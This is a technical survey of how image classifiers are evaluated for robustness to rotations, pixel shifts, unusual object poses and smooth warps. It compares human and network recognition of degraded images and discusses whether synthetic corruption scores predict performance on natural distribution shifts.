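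Changing an object's pose in three dimensions means turning the object or moving the camera around it. This hides some surfaces and reveals others that aren't in the original photograph. Researchers can't produce these new surfaces by rearranging the original pixels, so they need a 3D model or photographs from several sides. People can still name the object from some views but not others. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, show a hammerhead shark from angles that hide the shape of its head, and they expect people to mistake it for another kind of shark too.

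### Average and worst-case scores

A rotation test produces many versions of each picture, and the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a test shows 100 pictures at ten angles each, and two models each label 900 of the 1,000 versions correctly. Model C gets the same ten pictures wrong at every angle, while Model D gets every picture wrong at exactly one angle.

The average-case score is the share of all versions that a model labels correctly, which is 90% for both C and D. The worst-case score is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly at every angle, which is 90% for C and 0% for D. The average is the better guide when only ordinary variation in camera angle is expected. The worst case matters if an opponent can choose the angle, or if an object will pass through many angles and one mistake would have serious consequences.

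Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured both. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, a range they chose so that the pictures would still look similar to people. For the worst case they tried 31 angles combined with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each picture. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, trained in three ways:

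| Training | Unaltered pictures | One random version | Worst of 775 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| With the hardest of ten random versions | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Adding random rotations to training raised average accuracy on transformed pictures by 5 points, but it raised the worst-case score by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points.

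Comparing the two scores also shows that the standard network's failures concentrate on certain pictures, as with model C, though far from completely. If the network had failed independently on each version, with a 63% chance of success each time, it would have classified only about 1% of pictures correctly in all ten random tries. It did so for 47.8%.

A worst-case score also depends on how well the tester searches. Testers usually find damaging pixel changes with gradient methods, which adjust the input step by step in the direction that increases the network's error. When applied to the angle and shift, these methods left accuracy at 63.1%, hardly lower than with one randomly chosen angle and shift, because they got stuck at poor local solutions. Even the grid skips the angles between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 31.4%.

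The network's failures can't be mainly due to rotations cutting pieces off the picture. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in the frame, and accuracy still fell from 73.6% without a transformation to 46.6% with a random one and 15.4% in the worst case.

Robustness to small pixel changes didn't carry over to rotations and shifts, so a score on one would have been a bad guide to the other. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training against small adversarial pixel changes lowered worst-case accuracy under rotation and shift from 26.0% to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same kind of training raised it only from 2.8% to 6.0%.

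### Shifts of a single pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) used a much smaller change and did not search for a damaging one. They took 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, made two versions of each that differed by one pixel, and counted how often a network's top prediction changed.

Azulay and Weiss made the two versions of each photograph in four ways. In the first, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel. The third was the same except that a simple program filled the background with colours from the edges of the picture. In the fourth, they kept the small picture in place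 and enlarged it by one pixel. Placing the picture on a background keeps the whole scene, which cropping does not, but gives it an unusual border and size. They judged that people could not tell the two versions apart.

One publicly available ResNet-50 changed its prediction for 6% of pictures with the cropping method and 20% with the black background. Another ResNet-50, from a different software library, changed its prediction for 14% and 29%, respectively.

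These rates count every changed answer, whether it goes from right to wrong, from wrong to right or from one mistake to another, so they don't measure lost accuracy. Since the starting position is random, the first and second versions are equally good pictures on average, and a network should be about equally accurate on both. A test that reported only average accuracy would therefore miss the effect.

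Azulay and Weiss trace this sensitivity to small shifts to two causes. The first is subsampling. Convolutional networks look for the same local patterns all over the picture, but to save computation they keep the results only at every second position, and they do this several times. Suppose a pattern detector responds only when a wheel is exactly in the middle of its field. After a one-pixel shift, the response may fall on a position that the network discards. A small network without subsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, was completely insensitive to shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary one.

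The second cause is the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame, so networks trained on randomly shifted crops learn to ignore small shifts mainly in pictures of that kind. Azulay and Weiss found that the effect of a shift depended heavily on how closely a test picture resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the cropping method used in training.

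Newer networks do better, but how much better depends on the measure. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested models that include DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They define consistency as the probability that a random shift T from an allowed set leaves the output f the same, and adversarial robustness as the share of pictures for which every allowed shift does:

consistency = E_{x,T}[ f(x) = f(T(x)) ], adversarial robustness = E_x[ min_T ( f(x) = f(T(x)) ) ].

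The expression in round brackets counts as 1 if the outputs match and as 0 if they don't. The correct label appears in neither formula, so a model that is wrong in the same way every time scores perfectly. For one-pixel shifts the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Label unchanged, random shift | Label unchanged, worst shift | Most similar image unchanged, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% |
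| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% |

The last column concerns the model's internal description of the picture. Shifman and Weiss used this description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether the shift changed the match. Their prominent claim that a one-pixel shift matters for about 40% of pictures refers to this column. DINOv2's label changed for fewer than 7% of pictures, even with the worst shift. The 40% figure therefore matters mostly to people who build other programs on the internal description, and much less to those who only want a label.

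### Smooth deformations and relative stability

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, found that how little a classifier's output changes when an image is bent slightly is a poor way to tell good networks from bad ones, though it may seem a natural test. They proposed a ratio that works better.

Petrini and colleagues describe a warp τ by a small displacement τ(s) at each point s of a picture x, so that the warped picture has the value x(s − τ(s)) at s. The displacements are random sums of sine waves that are zero at the picture's edges. One parameter controls the strength of the warp and another controls how fine its ripples can be. If the warp is too strong for its fineness, it is no longer a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse), and single regions of the picture break into pieces. The researchers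 mostly used warps that move points by about one pixel.

They then compare the warp with random noise η that changes the pixel values by the same overall amount:

R_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

Here f is the network's output, and the angle brackets stand for a typical value (mainly the median) over test pictures and random warps or noise. An R_f of 1 means that warping a picture moves the output as much as noise of equal size does, while an R_f of 0.01 means that warping moves it a hundred times less, measured in squared distance.

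Before training, R_f was close to 1 for the networks they examined. Training brought modern architectures down to roughly 0.01 to 0.1, while in a simple fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, R_f rose. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of R_f and of the test error ε had a correlation of 0.97, and the points lay close to

ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

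By this formula, an R_f of 0.04 goes with an error of about 4%, and an R_f of 0.25 with about 10%.

The numerator alone is a poor guide. Petrini and colleagues divide both parts of the ratio by the typical squared difference between the outputs for two unrelated test pictures. They call the results D_f, for the warp, and G_f, for the noise, so R_f = D_f / G_f. In their experiments, G_f always grew with the amount of training data. When a network has to separate more examples, its output must change more steeply near the boundaries between classes, which makes it more sensitive to small changes of every kind. D_f sometimes rose with more data and sometimes fell, depending on the network and the data set.

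In an invented example, one network has D_f = 0.02 and G_f = 0.04, and a second has D_f = 0.05 and G_f = 1. Bending moves the first network's output less, so it has better raw stability. But relative to its sensitivity to noise, the first network is much more sensitive to bending, with an R_f of 0.5 compared with 0.05 for the second. The formula gives errors of about 14% for the first network and 4.5% for the second.

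Petrini and colleagues suggest that a low R_f helps a network learn, because the network can then apply a sharp boundary found from a few examples to all their bent versions. The correlation between R_f and the test error ε would also appear if good training lowered both. Because ε is measured on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, the result links tolerance of tiny warps to standard accuracy and isn't evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

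### Rendered objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects that might appear in traffic, such as a school bus, a park bench and a German shepherd. They placed the objects on a plain background and tested Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, on the resulting pictures. The network was 83% accurate on ordinary views, with the object upright and turned around its vertical axis. When they randomized all three rotation angles and the object's position, the network labelled 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object.

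The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places this work on the boundary between adversarial testing and out-of-distribution testing. The 3.09% is an average-case score, though, because the poses were sampled at random. It is so low partly because the range of poses is so wide. The object's distance from the camera was also random, and correct answers clustered at close range, so distance explains some of the failures. Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how many of the pictures people could name, and they call classifying an arbitrary pose ill-posed.

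In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues started with poses that the network had labelled correctly and randomly changed one value of the pose at a time. Changing the angle around the vertical axis caused an error in 69% of cases, and tipping the object forwards or backwards caused one in 83%. The smallest change in tip that caused an error was typically 8 degrees, but this is the minimum over about 100 tries, so it is closer to a worst-case result.

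They also report that ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. That is close to what we would expect if ResNet-50 fails on about 97% of random poses anyway. Their retraining experiment is more informative. After AlexNet trained on failing poses of the 30 objects, its error on new poses of the same objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. Its error on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%, so it had mostly learned the particular objects it was trained on.

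Abbas and Deny used a milder test on 38 networks. They kept 17 objects at a fixed distance and turned them around one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points, with an average of 29.5. When they turned the objects around all three axes and also changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. How fragile a network appears therefore depends heavily on the range of poses tested.

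### Image-plane changes as a substitute for viewpoint

A flat transformation of the image can reproduce some camera movements almost exactly. Rolling the camera rotates the picture, and turning it very slightly to one side shifts the scene. Some networks are designed to be insensitive to cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. But when a real camera turns, new scenery enters the frame instead. Shifman and Weiss found that a realistic one-pixel shift could still change which image such a network rated as most similar for about one picture in ten.

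Walking around an object reveals new surfaces, unlike rotating a picture of it. Abbas and Deny compared three conditions: rotating the whole picture, rotating only the object within the image plane, and turning the object out of the plane. For most networks, turning the object out of the plane was only slightly harder than rotating it within the plane. This suggests that flat rotation is a fair substitute for a change of viewpoint, except when testing networks trained on flat rotations. Noisy Student, whose training included rotated pictures, was very robust when the whole picture rotated but clearly less so in the other two conditions, so its score on a flat rotation test would overstate its tolerance of new viewpoints.

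Renders have a drawback too, since they may show views that people never encounter. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from videos in which people walk around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same classes, and four networks scored nearly the same on both. However, people who film an object such as a bench rarely show it from below or upside down. Renders are therefore the better test for a self-driving car, which may come across an overturned lorry, while the videos are the better test for an app that identifies furniture.

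Some researchers search for difficult viewpoints instead of sampling viewpoints. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) explains that ViewFool reconstructs an object from photographs taken from several sides, so it doesn't need a finished 3D model. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduces ImageNet-V+, a set of nearly 100,000 pictures from viewpoints that a related search selected for fooling classifiers. Accuracy on such a set is closer to a worst-case score and doesn't measure how often ordinary users would run into errors.

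### People and networks on unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added the human measurements that Alcorn and colleagues lacked. They rendered 147 pictures of 51 objects without backgrounds and tested 24 people. For each picture, people chose between the correct name and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would be right about half the time. Half the people first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each picture to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit.

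| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The first row is good evidence that these rotated pictures keep their labels, and few geometric tests have such evidence. It doesn't quite show that people could name the objects unaided, because both names were on the screen and every participant had already glimpsed the picture.

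Ollikka and colleagues chose the poses in a way that puts the networks at a disadvantage. Of the 96 rotated pictures, 45 show poses that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. The five classifiers scored 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two scores by that rate gives a rough estimate of 76% for the five classifiers on random poses. They would then trail people by less than the table shows, but still by more than 20 points.

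When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the classifiers but made different mistakes. The classifiers agreed significantly more with one another than with people about which pictures were hard. For example, the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people chose correctly. With so little viewing time, people had trouble with a jellyfish that the classifiers recognised, possibly by its markings.

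Gemini already matched people on these pictures in 2024, although other large models of the time did not. All of these models have since had successors, but more recent tests measure other abilities. *RotBench* (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked them to identify the rotation. None could reliably tell 90 from 270 degrees. This is a weakness, but a model could have it and still name every object correctly. A model whose output didn't depend on rotation at all would fail the test.

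*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared people with recent models on 13 spatial tasks. People scored 16 to 27 points higher than the best models on two tasks that require combining different views of a structure, but the best open-weight model beat the human average on four other tasks. Neither set of tasks involves naming an object in an unusual pose, so these scores don't show whether Gemini's result is now typical.

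## Experiments that compare people and models on deformed images

Ollikka and colleagues tested people without a time limit, which shows whether the labelled object is still recognizable in a deformed image. Few sets of deformed images come with such a check. Human accuracy also provides a standard for judging models. A model that labels 60% of heavily blurred photographs correctly looks poor if people label 95% correctly, but good if they label 50% correctly.

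### A choice among 16 categories after a brief glance

Most of the experiments below follow a procedure from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, all of which most people would call dogs, so the researchers grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, including dog, cat, bear, car, chair, bottle and oven. Random guessing among these categories is correct 6.25% of the time.

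In a typical trial, a person looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then sees the picture for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern replaces the picture for another 200 milliseconds, and the person has 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short exposure is meant to make the comparison fair. Standard networks process a picture in one pass from input to output, while the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. The noise pattern limits this feedback. The results therefore describe what people recognise at a glance.

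A network's 1,000 outputs also have to be converted into one of 16 answers. The 2018 experiments added up the probabilities of the classes in each category, and later experiments averaged them. The choice matters when a network is unsure. If it gives every class the same probability, adding makes "dog" a likely answer because that category includes so many breeds, while averaging gives all 16 categories the same score.

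These experiments use few people but many trials per person, in a dark room with a calibrated screen at a fixed distance. This measures each person precisely but gives a less reliable estimate of how much people differ. In one experiment with ten people, nine scored between 81% and 96% and the tenth scored 61%.

### Twelve ways to degrade a picture

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. They collected 82,880 trials in 12 experiments. Each experiment had five or six participants, except one on colour, which had three.

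The networks did about as well as people on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did slightly better on low-contrast pictures and on two manipulations of a picture's spatial frequencies. Their lead was larger on blur, uniform noise (a random value added to each pixel), high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), and rotations by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They also did much better on three distortions from the Eidolon toolbox.

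As the pictures became more distorted, people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong uniform noise "bottle". With one of the frequency manipulations, it favoured "dog" and "bird". Adding up class probabilities may have contributed to the preference for "dog", but the team found that class frequencies did not fully explain these biases, and the favoured answer changed with the distortion.

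### Sketches, edges and silhouettes

By 2021 there were many more kinds of model to test. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 test sets. They collected new human data for the 12 degradations because different people had seen different pictures in the earlier experiments, so those data couldn't be used to tell which individual pictures people found hard.

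| Test set | People | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches from ImageNet-Sketch | 7 | 800 |
| Stylised photographs | 5 | 800 |
| Edge drawings | 10 | 160 |
| Silhouettes | 10 | 160 |
| Cue-conflict images | 10 | 1,280 |
| Each of the 12 degradations | 4 | 1,120 or 1,280 |

In total, the human data cover 90 people and 85,120 trials. The data for edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images came from the paper that introduced Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues made the edge drawings by running an edge detector over 160 photographs of objects on a white background, and made the silhouettes by filling in each object with black. They had chosen photographs that four standard networks all classified correctly, so any errors those networks made on the altered versions must come from the alteration.

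Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, list the accuracy of every person and of 16 networks trained on ImageNet, which gives these averages and ranges:

| | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 87% (61–96%) | 75% (64–85%) |
| Sixteen networks | 23% (14–38%) | 45% (24–56%) |

The original labels clearly still fit most edge drawings, since people could name the object after seeing it for a fifth of a second, so the networks' low scores on these drawings are mostly real failures. The silhouettes are harder to judge because people were wrong on a quarter of the trials. We can't tell from this whether they needed more time or whether some outlines, such as a bear seen from the front, no longer identify the object.

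Models trained on more pictures did much better in the 2021 comparison. These are average accuracies over all 17 test sets:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 with SWSL training | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% |

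Geirhos and colleagues report that a ViT-L model scoring 73.3% exceeded the human average. Noisy Student beat people by a wide margin. The best models outperformed people on 12 test sets, but people remained more robust on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blur.

The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, so the 12-point difference between them must come from their training. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's results, the team relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a new ResNet-50 on it, but the new model was no more robust than an ordinary one. The amount of data seems more important, although a larger collection may also contain more pictures that resemble the test images.

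### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* measures how far their errors coincide with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Here, observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

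and error consistency is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. How consistent they are depends on how many of their 20 errors fall on the same pictures:

| Errors in common | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
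| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The formula only uses whether each answer is right. If a person calls a dog a cat and the network calls it an oven, that still counts as agreement.

On cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues found a consistency (κ) of 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. On edge drawings, the consistency between people and networks was also close to zero. The researchers concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

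However, these low values are hard to interpret because κ has an upper limit when the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, differ. *Beyond accuracy* derives this limit by showing that observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. With 87% accuracy for a person and 23% for a network, as on the edge drawings, agreement can be at most 0.36, while 0.30 is expected by chance. So κ can't be higher than about 0.09, even if the person makes no error that the network avoids. For ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, the limit is about 0.12, and its actual score is more than half of that. The accuracies already show clearly that people and networks differ on these pictures, and κ adds little to that evidence.

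The same limit affects a more optimistic result from 2021. Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people on the five test sets where people were more robust than models. The maximum possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches human accuracy, which may explain some of the trend.

The other 12 test sets are more informative because people and good models are closer in accuracy on them. On these sets, more robust models did not make more human-like errors. Averaged over all 17 sets, Noisy Student had a κ of 0.169 with people, barely above AlexNet's 0.165, although Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate. CLIP had the highest κ, at 0.281.

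Networks agree with one another much more. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but were both trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.44 between that ResNet-50 and another ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. The difference almost vanished on silhouettes (0.71 compared with 0.67), but overall, training data seem to matter more than architecture in determining which pictures a network gets wrong. Testing 50 networks trained on ImageNet therefore provides much less evidence than 50 independent tests would.

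### Texture and shape

Networks do badly on edge drawings, which lack texture but also look unlike anything in ImageNet, so this result doesn't show that networks depend on texture in ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They told people to click on the category they saw, without mentioning shape or texture.

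Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People chose the shape in about 78% of all trials. Given their shape bias, this means that roughly a fifth of their answers matched neither cue, which suggests that many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

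Geirhos and colleagues use this result to explain poor robustness. They argue that networks trained on ImageNet classify ordinary photographs mainly by texture too. Noise, rain and snow disturb local texture but leave an object's overall shape fairly stable, so a network that relies on texture will misclassify images that a network relying on shape would get right. As evidence, they report that training ResNet-50 on stylised pictures raised its shape bias to 81% and made it more robust to most distortions.

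*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites two papers that cast doubt on the link between shape bias and robustness. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) found that training on stylised pictures may itself improve robustness, independently of shape bias, which could also explain the evidence above. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises.

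In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues also tested five ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Networks with more adversarial training had a higher shape bias, but average accuracy on the 17 test sets was 54.5% with no adversarial training and 50.1% with the most. A higher shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to deformations.

Burgert and colleagues also dispute that cue-conflict images show what a network relies on. A network may classify such an image by texture because texture is the more conspicuous cue there, yet still depend on shape in other images. The images make texture conspicuous by spreading it over the background as well as the object. The "texture" also includes colours and small pieces of shape. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

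Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories and showed them to 20 people, using written category names instead of icons. To disturb global shape they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disturb local shape they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the original pictures:

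| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle is good evidence that texture alone isn't enough for the model, because accuracy collapses even though the texture inside each piece stays intact. However, they acknowledge that the new edges between the pieces may have caused some of the errors.

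The comparison between shape and texture is weaker because the two treatments were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, which used nearly the same filter settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. If the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape, ResNet-50's performance might have dropped much more.

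The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape, so their "texture" can include some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends on small details and makes little use of the overall outline, but neither shows that this dependence is the main reason the network fails on deformed images.

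### Sketches with a limited budget

A person who draws a sketch decides what to leave out, whereas an edge detector treats every object in the same way. With little time, someone might draw a rabbit as an oval with two long ears. *SEVA* (2023) uses this kind of abstraction to compare people and models. People drew some of its roughly 90,000 sketches under different time limits, and a program called CLIPasso drew others with different numbers of strokes. Other people then identified the sketches, with drawing time and number of strokes serving as a scale of how severe the abstraction was.

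*SEVA* compares models with people's responses as well as with the correct label. This is useful for sparse sketches, which can be ambiguous. Suppose a sketch is of a dog, and 60% of people call it a dog while 40% call it a fox. A model that is certain of "dog" would be correct, but a model that splits its confidence between the two would match people's responses more closely. This comparison measures similarity to people, which may not matter to a user who only needs correct labels.

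### Human parity and real-world relevance

The choice of images can change the result of a comparison between people and models. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped photographs or reduced their resolution step by step until most people no longer recognised them. The last step lowered recognition by an average of 71 percentage points for people and 14 for the algorithms, which Ullman and colleagues took as a sign that human vision works differently. But when later researchers let a network determine where the cropping stopped, recognition fell more for the network and only slightly for people. Burgert and colleagues' comparison raises a similar concern, because they mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence.

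Where models matched people in the experiments above, the people had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time, and Ollikka and colleagues' participants did considerably better on rotated objects when they had longer to look.

A model can also match people if it is trained on the deformations used in the test. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks similar to ResNet-50 on one distortion each, and every network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11 to 14% on a kind of noise missing from their training, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that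 noise.

People had never practised on most of these distortions, so their scores are evidence that they can handle unfamiliar pictures. An equal score from a model trained on web images may not be evidence of the same ability, because the model may have seen similar distortions in training. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP had probably not seen many Eidolon or cue-conflict images, but had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast ones.

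The difficulty people have with a deformation is a poor guide to its importance in practice. People fail to recognise images with strong Eidolon distortions, but no ordinary camera produces them, whereas greyscale photographs are common and easy for people to recognise. The 2021 average uses equal weights, like the mean corruption error, so the three Eidolon sets together count three times as much as blur, which every photographer encounters.

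A classifier may be able to use a picture that people can't recognize. The 2021 scores leave out conditions in which people average below 20%, including photographs reduced to 3% of their contrast. This is sensible when comparing errors, since people are often guessing in those conditions. But a picture that looks almost blank to a person may still contain small differences in brightness that a program can amplify. Anyone who wants a classifier for night photographs should test it on such pictures, even if people can't read them at a glance.

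## Correlations across large sets of models

If a test on deformed images has predictive validity, models that do well on it should also do well on unfamiliar, unaltered pictures. Researchers can check this by running many trained models on both kinds of picture and calculating how closely the scores correlate, usually with Pearson's r. This is 1 if the plotted scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The experiments with people can't establish predictive validity because they use only deformed pictures.

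Taori and colleagues found hardly any relation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2. A year later, Laugros and colleagues (2021) reported much stronger correlations in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. Much of the conflict may come from how the two teams' different measures treat standard accuracy.

### 204 models and seven natural shifts

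Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some models had ordinary training, some used methods meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and others learned from far more images than ImageNet contains.

The study used seven natural shifts. Four are newly collected test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more use the same videos to test consistency, and a model fails on a frame if it misclassifies that frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The seventh is ImageNet-A.

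On the four newly collected sets, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. The straight line fitted to the standard models had an r² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues think the last fit is looser because YTBB-Robust's categories match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps because the video sets are small. Fitting the ImageNet-A results required two lines, which meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

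For an ordinary ImageNet model, standard accuracy alone predicts accuracy on these newly collected sets well. A deformation test is worth running for this purpose only if it improves on that prediction.

### What corruption scores add

Accuracy on both corrupted and natural test sets rises with standard accuracy, so the raw scores on the two would correlate for that reason alone. Taori and colleagues therefore compared effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts. They left out the standard models, which define the baseline. Effective robustness on the averaged corruptions correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at r = 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

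The appendix repeats the calculation for each synthetic test. Here is a selection, in which the two averages differ from the headline figures by 0.01 on ImageNetV2:

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frame | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
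| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

Some single corruptions predict much better than the average. Brightness is the best predictor on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, while Gaussian noise is nearly useless there. No synthetic test predicts well on all the natural sets. Taori and colleagues limit their negative result to the aggregate scores that people had been using and leave open whether a particular deformation would do better.

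The negative correlation for fog probably comes from the adversarially trained models. These models do unusually well across neighbouring video frames, but adversarial training makes networks worse on low-contrast pictures, and a fog filter lowers contrast. An average over all corruptions therefore mixes scores whose correlations have opposite signs.

The highest figure in the table, 0.84, is less useful than it looks. On the worst nearby frame, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ResNet-50s without adversarial training. They thus had positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness.

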